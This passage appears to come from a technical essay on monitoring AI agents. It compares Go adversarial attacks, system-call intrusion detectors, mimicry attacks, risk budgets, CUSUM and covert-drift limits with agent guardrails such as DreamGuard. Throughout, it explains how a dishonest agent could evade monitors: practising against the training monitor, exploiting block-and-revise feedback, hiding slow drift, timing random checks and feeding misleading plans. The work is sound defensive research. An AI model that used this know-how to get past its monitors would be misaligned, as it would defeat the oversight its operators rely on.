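In the summer of 2026, KataGo released transformer networks of its own. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. The 56% loss rate of the May 2024 network is therefore a poor guide to how often the 2026 networks would lose to an opponent trained to find mistakes. But their greater strength doesn't show that the weakness has gone, because a network can be stronger in ordinary games without being better at resisting such an opponent.

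### How many tries an agent gets

The Go adversaries had far more practice than most monitored agents would get. The original circular adversary trained for 545 million steps. Tseng and colleagues give a rate of about 250,000 recorded positions per million steps, which implies some 136 million positions, or very roughly a million games. The versions of KataGo it faced did not learn from these games, while the adversary could learn from its losses and faced no other consequences for them.

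A deployed agent may have to succeed on its first attempt. Suppose it has a method that gets past the monitor 6% of the time, about the original adversary's success rate against Leela Zero. With fifty independent tries, it would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the operator shuts it down after the first blocked attempt, its chance is 6%.

If one alarm shuts an agent down, false alarms will end some harmless runs early. At a false alarm rate of 1% per action, about 40% of harmless 50-step runs would end this way. SafePred instead returns a blocked action to the agent for revision. This lets harmless runs continue, but it also gives a dishonest agent another try and some information about the monitor. An operator could limit both by allowing revisions for minor risks and stopping the run for serious ones.

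An agent can also practise before deployment. If developers train it with the same monitor they will use later, it can make many attempts during training. If the monitor uses a public model, someone else can practise on a copy. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could develop a method on an open system and use it against a closed one. Their Go expert learned the adversary's method from records of its games alone, so limiting an agent's own attempts gives little protection if it can learn a general weakness from someone else's.

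Monitors also differ from KataGo in that they can refuse every option, which a Go player cannot do. But a monitor leaves the choice of action to the agent, whereas the Go adversary had to get KataGo to build the ring. The monitor's model is also less accurate than KataGo's, and the world it has to predict is much less orderly than Go. The Go results therefore do not establish how often agents would get past monitors. They show that a very strong forecaster can have a weakness that ordinary use does not reveal, since people had played and studied with KataGo for years without exploiting this one.

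Developers can train an adversary against their own monitor to look for such weaknesses before an agent does. Finding attacks takes much more computing than blocking known ones. In the nine-round defence, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues suggest ways to generate varied attacks with less computing, and defences that update while an adversary is still learning, so that it has no fixed target. A defence is better judged by how often a newly trained adversary beats it, and after how many attempts, than by its success against a known attack.

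## What intrusion detection learned about limited windows

Some intrusion detectors are simple enough that a researcher can work out exactly what they will miss. Nobody could list the positions KataGo misjudges, so researchers had to train adversaries to find them. The best studied of these detectors is stide, from a group at the University of New Mexico. *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) gave evidence that short runs of system calls distinguish normal from abnormal operation in several common programs. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for instance to open a file or start another program. Without such requests, a program can do little lasting damage to the rest of the computer.

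Stide's main setting is its window length, N. During training, it stores every run of N consecutive calls from a record of normal operation. In use, it checks each run of N consecutive calls the program makes and reports a mismatch if that run is not in the store. A run counts as normal even if it occurred only once in training. Stide can also count recent mismatches before it raises an alarm, but this cannot help it detect an event that caused no mismatch.

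### A new run made of familiar pieces

Suppose a program makes only three kinds of call, A, B and C, and the record of normal operation is A B C A C B. With N = 2, stide stores AB, BC, CA, AC and CB. With N = 3, it stores ABC, BCA, CAC and ACB. The program now makes the calls B C A B. All three pairs in this run are in the store, so with N = 2 stide reports nothing. With N = 3, it reports a mismatch at CAB.

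CAB is a minimal foreign sequence, meaning that it never occurs in the training data but every shorter run inside it does. A detector with a window of two would miss it even if the program repeated CAB indefinitely, because the repetition adds only the pair BC, which is also in the training data.

Lin and colleagues' example of a leaked file can have the same structure. Staff may often find an internal file and move it to a workspace folder, and may often move a file there and then share it publicly, but may never have done all three steps in sequence.

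### Why a window of six worked

Hofmeyr and colleagues needed a window of at least six calls to detect every intrusion in their data. Other researchers used the same number without knowing why it worked, and one group found that a window of two did just as well on its own data.

In *Why 6?*, Tan and Maxion (2002) first examined an explanation that other researchers had proposed for detectors that use probabilities. It is based on conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the next call is when the previous ones are known. In the New Mexico data, this uncertainty almost disappears once the runs reach six or seven calls, so longer windows would seem to add little. But Tan and Maxion found the same drop at six in completely random data, where earlier symbols don't help predict the next. Sample size probably explains the drop, because most long runs in a limited sample occur only once,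 so each one appears to determine what follows. Tan and Maxion also ran stide on eleven pairs of streams, from highly regular to completely random. Stide found the one unfamiliar symbol in each test stream without a false alarm, so regularity could not be the reason it needed six.

Their explanation was that one of the intrusions contained no new sequence shorter than six calls. To test how much the length of a new sequence matters, they generated a training stream of a million elements from an alphabet of eight symbols. About 98% of the stream repeated one cycle of eight, and the rest supplied rare runs, each making up at most 0.5% of the data. Each test stream repeated the same cycle, except for one minimal foreign sequence that they built from rare runs. They chose each sequence so that joining it to the cycle created no other new runs. The sequences were 2 to 9 elements long and the windows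 2 to 15, which gave 112 combinations.

Stide detected the sequence whenever the window was at least as long as the sequence, and never when it was shorter. For example, a window of eight missed a sequence of nine elements, just as a window of two did. Stide missed 28 of the 112 combinations of window and sequence length, and in those its output was the same as for normal data.

The real data fitted this pattern. Tan and Maxion examined eleven records of intrusions, and ten of them contained a minimal foreign sequence of two calls. The other contained only one minimal foreign sequence, which was six calls long. Detecting every intrusion in a set therefore requires a window at least as long as the shortest foreign sequence in each, which for these records is six calls.

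A designer cannot calculate that number from normal data alone, because normal data contain no foreign sequences. Tan and Maxion also point out that nobody had shown that the six-call sequence was part of the attack. It may have been a harmless event missing from the training data, in which case the requirement for a window of six came from a false alarm.

### What it costs to flag rare events

Tan and Maxion also ran a Markov detector on the same streams. It estimates how probable each event is given the events just before it, and it detected the inserted sequence at every window length. The pieces of the sequence had appeared in the training data, but only rarely, so the detector could flag them even when its window was too short to contain the whole sequence. Stide ignores frequency, so it could not flag those pieces.

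This advantage depends on the pieces being rare. If CA and AB were both common in the three-letter example, a Markov detector with a window of two would not flag CAB as improbable. Tan and Maxion inserted only sequences made of rare pieces, so their results do not show how well the detector handles new arrangements of common pieces.

Flagging rare events also causes false alarms, because programs do rare things in normal operation. The experiment could not measure how often this happens, because the background of the test streams contained only the most common runs. For a program that makes 250,000 calls a day, a detector that flags the rarest 0.1% of normal events would raise 250 false alarms daily. The designer could set it to flag only events that never occurred in training, but then it would no longer flag rare pieces and would lose its advantage over stide.

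### What it costs to lengthen the window

Tan and Maxion expected an unnecessarily long window to use more computing power but not to reduce accuracy. Inoue and Somayaji (2007), in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*, found that it also causes a great many false alarms. They compared stide's method with an older one called lookahead pairs, which does not forecast anything despite its name. Their data were calls from named, a program that translates internet names into addresses, with 21 days for training and 12 for testing.

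| Window | Stide's method: false alarms a day | Stide's method: runs it accepts | Lookahead pairs: false alarms a day | Lookahead pairs: runs it accepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 calls | 9 | 958 | 0.3 | 9.4 million |
| 12 calls | 55 | about 3,600 | 1.5 | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 32 calls | 1,534 | about 49,000 | 7 | 1.1 × 10⁴⁴ |

A longer window still detects every new run of calls that a shorter one would, because any run that contains a new shorter run is itself new. But there are far more possible runs of 32 calls than of six, and normal operation keeps producing ones that were absent from training. With a window of 32 calls, stide's method raised more than one false alarm a minute.

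The lookahead-pairs method checks the latest call against each earlier call in the window separately. In the three-letter example with N = 3, it accepts CBC, which never appeared in training, because training contained B immediately before C and, elsewhere, C two places before another C. This leniency explains the low number of false alarms, but with a window of six the method also accepts almost 10,000 times as many runs as stide does.

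In the New Mexico group's tests, the two methods detected attacks about equally well with windows of six to ten. But those tests used ordinary recorded attacks. An intruder who knew the method could look for something harmful among the millions of extra runs. Inoue and Somayaji acknowledge that the leniency may make this easier, and they suggest longer windows as a partial remedy.

### Computing whether undetected harm is possible

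A mimicry attack is an intrusion that shows the detector only behaviour it has learned to classify as normal. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) developed a test for whether such an attack is possible against a given detector. A defender can run this test before relying on the detector.

The test represents the detector as an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads a sequence one item at a time and changes state after each. For a detector with a six-call window, each state is a list of the last five calls. If the next call completes a six-call run in the store, the automaton moves to the state for the new last five calls. Otherwise, it moves to an alarm state and stays there. Let A be the set of all call sequences that never reach the alarm state.

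The defender then builds a second automaton, which accepts the set M of sequences that achieve a specified harm. Undetected harm is possible exactly when A and M overlap. A program can check this by running the two automata side by side and searching for a combined state in which both accept. The number of combined states is at most the product of the two automata's sizes. Wagner and Soto's detector automaton typically had a few thousand states and their harm automaton about half a dozen, so the search took less than a second.

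In the three-letter example, let M be the set of all sequences that contain CAB. With N = 2, the sequence BCAB belongs to both A and M, so the detector has a blind spot. With N = 3, any sequence containing CAB raises the alarm, so A and M don't overlap.

An empty overlap proves that nothing in M can get past the detector as modelled, which test attacks could not prove, however many were run. But the proof covers only the harm that the defender thought to include in M. Wagner and Soto applied the test to one exploit, one server program and one detector. The overlap was empty for the original exploit but not for a modified version, which they never ran against a protected machine.

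They did not measure how much the store of normal runs varies between computers. *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 2008) reports that it can vary a great deal. Only 29% of the runs that one printing program produced at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also occurred when the same program ran at the University of New Mexico. An attack that fits one installation may therefore fail at another, and a defender who finds no overlap on one computer should repeat the test on others.

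*Automated discovery of mimicry attacks* (2006) defines harm as an unsafe state of the operating system and searches for sequences that the detector accepts but that lead to such a state. This brings the test closer to lookahead.

### Checking arguments and program state

Stide records that a program opened a file but not which file, so it cannot distinguish opening a shared library from opening the password file. Wagner and Soto advised designers to check each call's arguments, such as the file name, and its return code, which shows whether the call succeeded.

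Mutz, Valeur and colleagues (2006), in *Anomalous System Call Detection*, built a detector that learns what arguments are normal for each program and each kind of call. One of its models looks at the length of text arguments. If normal lengths have mean μ and variance σ², a text of length l above the mean gets the score

σ² / (l − μ)²

This is an upper limit on the probability of a deviation this large, whatever the distribution of lengths. Suppose normal file names have a mean length of 20 characters and a variance of 25. A name of 30 characters scores 0.25, while one of 120 characters scores 0.0025 and looks suspicious. Other models score different features, such as the mix of characters, and the detector combines all the scores into one verdict.

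Checking arguments makes it harder for an intruder to hide an unusual request inside a familiar kind of call. However, Mutz and colleagues state that their detector will miss an attack that does not affect the arguments or whose arguments look the same as normal ones. It also checks each call alone, so it lacks the information about order that stide uses. A detector can check both arguments and order, but Forrest and colleagues report that one such system ran four to ten times more slowly when it included arguments. Return codes keep the detector from treating a failed call as if it had worked, but they do not show whether a successful call serves a harmful purpose.

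Another approach is to check where in the program each call comes from. Gao, Reiter and Song (2004), in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, studied detectors that read part of the program's memory whenever the program makes a call. These detectors can read the program counter, which gives the current position in the code, and the return addresses, which show which functions are waiting to resume. This stops an intruder from passing off a call from one part of the program as the same call from another.

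Gao and colleagues tested these detectors on server programs by computing the shortest sequence of calls that contained a chosen attack and raised no alarm. For one version of the Apache web server, that sequence had 28 calls when the detector checked return addresses and stored one earlier call. When the detector stored two, no such sequence existed. Detailed information about each call made up for a very short memory, at least for this program and this attack. Reading the addresses added just under 6% to the running time of a large test job.

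Using program state can also reduce false alarms. Forrest and colleagues describe an earlier detector that used the program counter. It raised fewer false alarms than a detector based on short runs and needed about a tenth of the training to reach a stable picture of normal behaviour.

The detector still has a weakness, because it reads this information from memory that the intruder may control. Gao and colleagues warn that a capable intruder could forge it. A monitor for language-model agents has a similar problem if it relies on the agent's account of what it is doing. For instance, SafePred's world model reads the agent's current plan, which a dishonest agent could make misleading.

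### Tighter and less predictable profiles

Wagner and Soto also advised designers to keep the profile of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible. Runs from different parts of a program can combine into sequences that the program's own code could never produce, and a tighter profile excludes many of these.

Inoue and Somayaji (2006), in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, explain why this has a drawback. Let S be the set of behaviour that is actually safe. The detector misses harmful behaviour that is in A but outside S, and it raises false alarms on behaviour that is in S but outside A. Shrinking A reduces the misses, but it adds false alarms when it removes safe behaviour. Detectors that examine more features can draw the boundary more precisely, but they need more training to see enough normal behaviour.

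Some researchers avoided the false alarms by deriving the profile from the program's code instead of from records of its use. Such a profile includes everything the program can legitimately do, so normal operation never raises an alarm, but it also includes dangerous features that hardly anyone uses. Inoue and Somayaji went back to the attacks in the New Mexico group's first study and found that most relied on existing code, such as a rarely used mail option. Only one attack injected new code in a way that a profile derived from the program's code could reasonably have caught, and it was also the only one that an intruder could reasonably have turned into a mimicry attack.

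They conclude that detectors shouldn't be judged only by how well they resist mimicry, because designers had improved that resistance by giving up the ability to detect other attacks. They recommend combining several simple profiles that observe different things, each tuned to raise few false alarms. An intruder would then have to look normal in several respects at once, although harmful behavior that did so in all of them would still go undetected.

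A milder response to alarms can make a strict profile more tolerable. The detector that Wagner and Soto tested, pH, slows a program down instead of stopping it, so an isolated false alarm causes a delay that users rarely notice.

Inoue and Somayaji's 2007 paper proposes a detector that has a long window but checks only some of the positions in it, chosen by a random mask. An intruder who does not know the mask has to make the whole window look normal. With stide's method, checking ten positions in a 32-call window cut false alarms on the `named` data from 1,534 a day to about 16.

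A masked detector can miss short sequences because it skips some positions. One of Inoue and Somayaji's example masks checks eight of 20 positions, no three of them in a row. A detector with this mask could never check CAB as a unit, although it might detect an unfamiliar combination of one of those calls with others further away. Masked and unmasked detectors found similar numbers of mismatches on the one recorded exploit they report, but this is little evidence about an intruder who adapts.

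The mask also has to stay secret. Inoue and Somayaji expect an intruder would need many, potentially thousands, of attempts to discover it, and that administrators would probably notice first. That protection disappears if an agent trains with the same mask it will face later. Drawing a new mask for each run would prevent the agent from learning any one mask, but the agent could still learn behaviour that passes most of them.

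Gao and colleagues suggest randomising the program instead of the detector. If each installation arranges the program's functions differently in memory, an intruder cannot know in advance which addresses to forge. They note that code already running inside the program could still find the addresses by searching its memory.

### How far the comparison with lookahead goes

Lengthening a detector's window or a monitor's horizon may not help at all until it is long enough, as in Brorholt and colleagues' crossroads environment. The horizon a monitor needs depends on the harm, so a designer cannot find it by watching harmless behaviour. Thomas and colleagues assume that harm follows a dead end within H* steps, and H* has the same role as the length of the longest "shortest foreign sequence" in Tan and Maxion's rule.

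The comparison doesn't extend to what the two kinds of monitor check. A detector checks whether behaviour resembles past behaviour, while a lookahead monitor predicts what the behaviour will lead to. A car travelling at full speed on an open road is behaving normally, so a detector trained on ordinary driving might not flag it as it approaches the cliff. A lookahead monitor with a long enough horizon and an accurate model would make it brake. Conversely, a detector might flag an unfamiliar but harmless detour that a lookahead monitor would allow.

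A longer horizon only adds computing time for a monitor that has exact forecasts and requires just one safe continuation, but a longer window also makes an intrusion detector flag more harmless behaviour.

This distinction is less clear for learned world models. They forecast consequences, but they learn from what usually followed similar actions, so an unfamiliar route to harm can mislead them much as a familiar-looking attack misleads a detector. Their forecasts can also become less reliable the further ahead they look, so a longer horizon may cause false alarms after all, as it did for Ju, Peters and Arenz's four-legged robot.

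The automaton test works only for monitors with a manageable number of states. ProbGuard comes close to meeting this condition, because its Markov chain covers only a few yes-or-no facts. A designer could search its model for allowed sequences that end in harm, though the result would hold only as far as those facts capture what matters. A guardrail that asks a language model for a written forecast has no such list of states, so its designers have to look for blind spots by experiment, as the Go researchers did.

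## Harm spread over many small steps

Under Scarbro and colleagues' bound, a 1% risk allowed at each of 100 steps can add up to about 63% over the whole run. Looking further ahead does not lower that bound.

To keep the total risk at 1% over 100 steps, the designer could lower the limit for each step to about 0.01%. But the monitor would then block a single action with a 1% risk even if the other 99 steps carried none, and the designer would need to know in advance how long the run will last.

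### A budget for risk

A risk budget instead limits the total risk over the whole run. The agent starts with an allowance and uses it up as it takes risks. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) do this by attaching a number q to every state, where q is the highest probability the agent may still accept of ever reaching an unsafe state. At the start, q equals p, the limit for the run.

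Before training, an algorithm computes β(s), a slight overestimate of the lowest probability of harm that any policy could achieve from each state s. The estimate covers an unlimited future, so the shield has no horizon. It has to be an overestimate because an underestimate would let the agent enter states more dangerous than its budget allows.

When the agent picks an action a, it also assigns a new allowance α(s′) to each state s′ that might follow. The shield enforces two conditions:

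Σ P(s′ | s, a) × α(s′) ≤ q

α(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′

The first condition keeps the average allowance from rising, so the agent can shift risk between possible futures but cannot add any. The second ensures that the agent always has enough allowance left to continue in the safest way. An unsafe state has β = 1, so it needs an allowance of 1.

In Könighofer and colleagues' example, an agent makes four moves that can each carry a 10% risk, so taking the risk every time gives a total risk of 34%. If the total budget is 10%, the first risky move has to satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × α ≤ 0.1, where α is the risk allowed over the remaining moves if the agent survives. This makes α zero, so the remaining moves must all be safe and the total risk stays at 10%. With a budget of 20%, the agent would have 11.1% left after surviving one risky move and 1.2% after surviving a second.

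Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state stays at or below p, both during and after training. The proof covers every policy that chooses actions based on the current state and allowance. It requires a finite number of states, known probabilities for everything relevant to safety, and a starting state from which a risk of p or less is achievable. The shield does not need to model the rest of the environment. In a version of Pac-Man, it could ignore the coins and track only the player and the ghost, which still left more than 100,000 states.

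Shielded agents stayed within their total risk limits throughout tests in small simulated environments, with runs of 40 to 1,000 steps and limits between 0.1% and 5%. In one environment, an agent had to get past a field of lava with a total risk of at most 1%, although 4% of its moves went in a random direction. An agent without a shield quickly learned to head straight for the goal. The shielded agent took much longer to learn, but it found a safe route.

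The guarantee limits a run's risk as measured at its start. An agent can give most possible futures an allowance of zero and one unlikely future a very high allowance, so the shield can permit serious risk if that future occurs. Each new run also starts with a full budget, so if an operator splits a job into ten runs with a 1% budget each, the total risk can be as high as 9.6%. The budget should therefore cover the whole job.

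A later method, *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025), doesn't require known probabilities. It deducts from the budget using a learned estimate of future harm. It guarantees a limit on expected harm, but the limit loosens as the estimate becomes less accurate. The method also discounts later harm, which is a drawback if the main concern is delayed harm. With a discount of 1% per step, harm at step 300 counts for about 5% of what it would count at the start.

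A guardrail for language-model agents would have to subtract each step's forecast harm from its budget. If the world model forecasts zero harm for a harmful step, that step leaves the budget unchanged.

### What a running sum allows

Harm can also build up through small deviations, such as a sensor reading that is slightly too low every second. Detectors in industrial plants predict each reading and compare it with the real one. The difference, r, is called the residual. A stateless detector judges each residual alone and raises an alarm if it is too large. A stateful detector carries evidence forward from earlier steps. One standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

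S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + |r_t| − δ)

The sum starts at zero. When the sum exceeds a threshold τ, the detector raises an alarm and resets the sum to zero. The designer sets δ a little above the average size of the residual in normal operation, so ordinary errors don't make the sum climb.

This rule limits how much deviation can go undetected. Since max(0, x) is never less than x, each step adds at least |r_t| − δ to the sum. After n steps, S_n is therefore at least the total of all the |r_t| minus nδ. If there has been no alarm, S_n is at most τ, and so

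|r_1| + |r_2| + … + |r_n| ≤ τ + nδ

The table compares this limit with that of a stateless detector that allows a deviation of 1 at every step.

| Steps | Stateless, limit of 1 per step | CUSUM, δ = 0.2 and τ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 203 |

The stateless detector is stricter for the first three steps, so it makes sense to run it alongside CUSUM. CUSUM still allows a drift of δ per step, and the total drift has no upper limit. A more accurate model of the plant makes normal residuals smaller, which lets the designer lower δ and slow the drift.

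### Undetected attacks on water and power systems

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), measured how much damage such drift can do. They assumed an attacker who controls a sensor or a piece of equipment, knows the detector's model and thresholds, and adapts so that no alarm ever sounds. Since this makes the detection rate zero, they instead measured how far the attacker could push the system per unit of time, comparing detectors with the same average time between false alarms.

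In a room-sized water treatment plant, the stateful detector caught every attack in the first round of tests, when attackers did not adapt to it. Attackers who did adapt could bring the water's pH below 5, where the acid damages membranes and pipes. This took less than three minutes when the detector used a linear model of the plant. With the most detailed nonlinear model, it took more than five, but no model prevented it given enough time.

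In another part of the plant, the attacker falsified the reading of a tank's water level. The controller closes the inlet at 0.8 metres and the tank overflows at 1.1, so a reading 0.3 metres too low can cause a spill. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks lasting 40 minutes on average. The stateless detector allowed large spills unless its threshold was so low that it raised a great many false alarms. The CUSUM detector could prevent a spill while raising a false alarm about once every 170 minutes.

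CUSUM also did better on recorded traffic from a water utility with more than 100 controllers. The researchers reduced the possible damage further there by predicting each signal from its own past and from a closely related signal. This helps as long as the attacker controls only one of the two signals.

The controller's design also mattered in a simulated power grid meant to run at 60 hertz. When the controller responded only to the current error, an attacker who had taken over the equipment could hold the frequency away from 60 without detection. A controller that also responded to the sum of past errors brought the frequency back to 60. The temporary deviation could still be serious, because a sudden change of more than 0.5 hertz can damage generators. The second controller also gave no lasting protection against false sensor readings.

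Most of the earlier work that Urbina and colleagues surveyed used stateless tests, although they found that stateful detectors did better, with one exception. In the power grid, the stateless detector did better at thresholds so low that false alarms came every few seconds.

They also point out that an attacker who controls every sensor and every piece of equipment can keep the residual at zero while driving the plant into any state, so a running sum of the residual won't detect the attack. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) accepts that some attacks will escape any detector of the kind it studies, and chooses the detector that minimises the damage those attacks can do.

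### How much drift noise can hide

CUSUM allows drift in proportion to the length of the run because it subtracts δ at every step. A detector that keeps all the evidence can do better if it has an exact model of normal behavior. Suppose each observation contains independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the agent adds a small amount m at each step. After n steps, the drift totals nm, but the noise partly cancels out, so its sum has a standard deviation of only σ√n.

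With σ = 1 and n = 100, the summed noise has a standard deviation of 10. If the drift totals 60, a detector that raises an alarm when the sum exceeds 30 has about a 0.1% chance of missing it, and the same chance of a false alarm when there is no drift. Over 10,000 steps, a drift of 600 would be equally easy to detect. The noise grows as the square root of n, so a total drift that grows faster than that is eventually detected.

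Smaller drifts can stay hidden from every detector. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, study a sender who hides a radio signal in noise. Their mathematical tools also apply to drift. For the best possible test,

P(false alarm) + P(miss) = 1 − V

where V is the total variation distance between what the detector observes with and without the drift. Guessing gives a sum of 1, so a small V means that the detector is nearly useless. V is at most √(D/2), where D is the relative entropy, another measure of how different the two cases look. For Gaussian noise, D = nm²/2σ², and so

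V ≤ m√n / 2σ

V stays at or below a small number ε if the total drift nm is at most 2εσ√n. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is a drift of 2 over 100 steps and 20 over 10,000 steps, so an agent can hide only 10 times as much drift in a run 100 times as long.

Bash and colleagues prove the corresponding result for messages, which is that the number of bits a sender can hide grows as the square root of the length of the transmission. A sender who tries to hide more will either be detected or send a message the receiver can't understand. Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, find the same growth for a wider range of channels, provided that no mixture of signals looks exactly like silence. The equivalent condition for a monitor is that no mixture of harmful actions looks exactly like normal behaviour. If one does, remembering the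 whole run doesn't help the monitor detect it.

The square-root limit also depends on a known baseline. Without one, hidden drift can again grow in proportion to n. Suppose the designer knows only that the normal average lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If it is actually zero, a drift of 0.1 per step looks just like a harmless run whose normal average is 0.1. Over 10,000 steps the drift adds up to 1,000, well above the 600 that a detector with a known baseline would almost certainly catch.

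Signal engineers call this kind of barrier an SNR wall, after the signal-to-noise ratio. *BCI-Walls* (2022), a paper on detecting brain signals, places the wall at ρ − 1/ρ, where ρ is the factor by which the noise level is uncertain. If ρ is 1.1, a signal with less than about 19% of the noise's power can't be detected reliably, however long the recording. Bollig, Disch and colleagues (2016) prove in *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing* that uncertainty about how the noise is correlated can also create a wall.

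If a detector keeps updating its baseline from recent behaviour, a slow drift gradually becomes part of what counts as normal, but if it never updates the baseline, harmless changes set off alarms.

Both difficulties apply to language-model agents. The normal number of files opened or messages sent depends on the task. A difficult task can also produce many unusual steps in a row, and these cancel out less than independent noise would. The square-root limit is therefore a best case for the defender.

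### Random deep checks

A monitor can also examine the whole run thoroughly at random steps. It might read the full history, inspect the files the agent has changed and compare the permissions the agent holds with those the task needs. Such a check would be too slow and expensive to run at every step. But if each step has a 5% chance of triggering a check, and any check would reveal the problem, the chance of detection within 40 steps is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. An average of two checks would be run over those 40 steps.

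However, the chance of detection falls to 23% if the problem is visible for only five steps. It also depends on how the checks fail. If each check has an independent 50% chance of noticing the problem, the chance of detection within 40 steps falls to 64%. If the checks instead always miss the same half of problems, perhaps because the reviewing model doesn't recognise them as harmful, the chance is 44%, and more frequent checks can never raise it above 50%.

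Checking steps at random produces fewer false alarms than checking every step. If each thorough check has an independent 1% chance of raising a false alarm, checking all 40 steps would interrupt 33% of harmless runs. Checking a random 5% of steps would interrupt about 2%.

The main drawback is that the first check comes after 20 steps on average, so this method suits damage that builds up slowly or can be undone. A designer can make irreversible actions, such as deleting backups or publishing a file, always trigger a check. The agent must not be able to predict the other checks, or it could behave well only when one is due.

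### DreamGuard's running risk state

DreamGuard carries evidence forward in a recurrent neural network, which updates a fixed-size state with each new observation and action. It doesn't reread the history, so a check takes about 25 milliseconds. In the same tests, SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds.

The monitor's network predicts only the state that will follow the proposed action, and uses that prediction to score immediate hazard and growing risk. In training, the target for the growing-risk score is 1 for the action just before the first hazardous one, 0.51 for the action before that and 0.26 for the one before that. The target for earlier actions is zero, so the network isn't trained to warn more than three steps ahead.

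DreamGuard then smooths this second score in two ways. It averages the score over a short window, for which Lin and colleagues tried lengths of two to four steps. It also computes a moving average that gives older scores less weight. At the slowest decay they tried, a score loses about half its weight every three steps.

DreamGuard's averages set no limit on total risk. If every step scores 0.1, the average stays at 0.1 whether the run lasts 10 steps or 1,000. A CUSUM detector with δ = 0.05 keeps a running total, which would rise by 0.05 at each step and eventually trigger an alarm. The recurrent state can carry older information, but only to the extent that training has made that information useful for the scores.

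Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps. They then used the same thresholds on three benchmarks that mostly contain immediate hazards.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
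| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

On SafetyDrift, successful interventions came an average of 3.6 steps before the first hazardous action. But the test was probably small, because all the detection and false-alarm rates reported for that benchmark fit a set of 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. In a set that size, a 3.7% false-alarm rate would be one false alarm. On ASSE-Security, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in only 34.8% of unsafe runs.

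Carrying a state forward mainly reduced false alarms. On ASSE-Security, a version without the recurrent state flagged every unsafe run but also 73.7% of the safe ones. Removing only the averages had a much smaller effect, lowering the share of unsafe runs flagged from 77.2% to 70.1% and raising false alarms by about one percentage point.

Lin and colleagues also ran DreamGuard alongside a working agent on 48 harmful and 52 harmless cases. The safety rate on the harmful cases was 72.9%, compared with 18.8% without a guardrail. On the harmless cases, the agent's utility rate fell from 94.2% to 90.4%. These runs lasted at most six steps, so they provide little evidence about long tasks.

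### Recognising a failure from part of a run

*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to monitor a live run, before its outcome is known, in teams of language-model agents that write code, solve mathematics problems or search for information. After each step, an auditor either lets the run continue or raises an alarm and names the step that went wrong. The auditor is meant to find the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. The failures studied are wrong answers and broken programs, not deliberate harm.

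The researchers trained a small language model in two stages. They first trained it on pairs of partial runs, one ending just before the decisive error and the other one step later, just after it. They then rewarded the model for naming the right step and the agent responsible. They made some of the training examples by inserting an error into a successful run and letting the agents continue from there.

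The trained auditor scored 66.4 on a measure that combines missed errors with wrongly placed alarms, compared with 46.6 for the best general model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Most of the practical difference was in false alarms. The auditor interrupted 2.4% of successful runs, while DeepSeek interrupted 43.2%. They were closer on failed runs, where the auditor found the exact step in 59.5% and DeepSeek in 54.0%.

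At these rates, if 20 of 1,000 runs contained a decisive error, the trained auditor would place about 12 alarms correctly and interrupt 24 sound runs. DeepSeek would place about 11 correctly and interrupt 423 sound runs.

Safety failures seem harder to recognise early. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 596 runs, most of them synthetic, that average 24 steps. Nobody attacks the agents, but 430 of the runs contain a dangerous mistake, such as sending a payment without confirming the recipient. The researchers asked language models to judge complete runs, and then partial ones that stopped right after the first risky action.

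The published scores are enough to calculate how many runs each model flagged. The table shows this for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model on complete synthetic runs.

| What the model saw | Risky runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete run | 350 of 400 (88%) | 33 of 136 (24%) |
| Partial run | 161 of 400 (40%) | 26 of 400 (7%) |

GPT-5.5 had the best overall score on partial runs. It flagged 180 of the 400 risky ones and 52 of the 400 safe ones. Some models built specifically as guards flagged nearly every partial run, while others flagged almost none.

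Part of the drop is unavoidable, because a complete run often shows the consequences of a mistake. But the models also had trouble finding the mistake in complete runs. When they had to locate the risky step to within three steps and identify the exact type of error, the best model scored below 37 out of 100. People trained on the same guidelines scored 73.

### The cost of false alarms on long tasks

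The partial-run test asked for one verdict on each safe run, but a live monitor gives a verdict at every step. If errors were independent, a monitor with Claude's 6.5% false-alarm rate at every step would interrupt about 80% of safe 24-step runs. Errors within a run are usually related, so the real figure would be lower.

Lin and colleagues set DreamGuard's thresholds to limit this build-up of false alarms. They take the highest score from each safe run in the calibration data, then set the threshold so that only a chosen share of runs exceed it. This controls false alarms per run, provided the calibration runs resemble the real ones in both length and content. If 5% of safe ten-step runs set off an alarm, about 40% of safe 100-step runs would too, assuming each ten-step stretch is independent.

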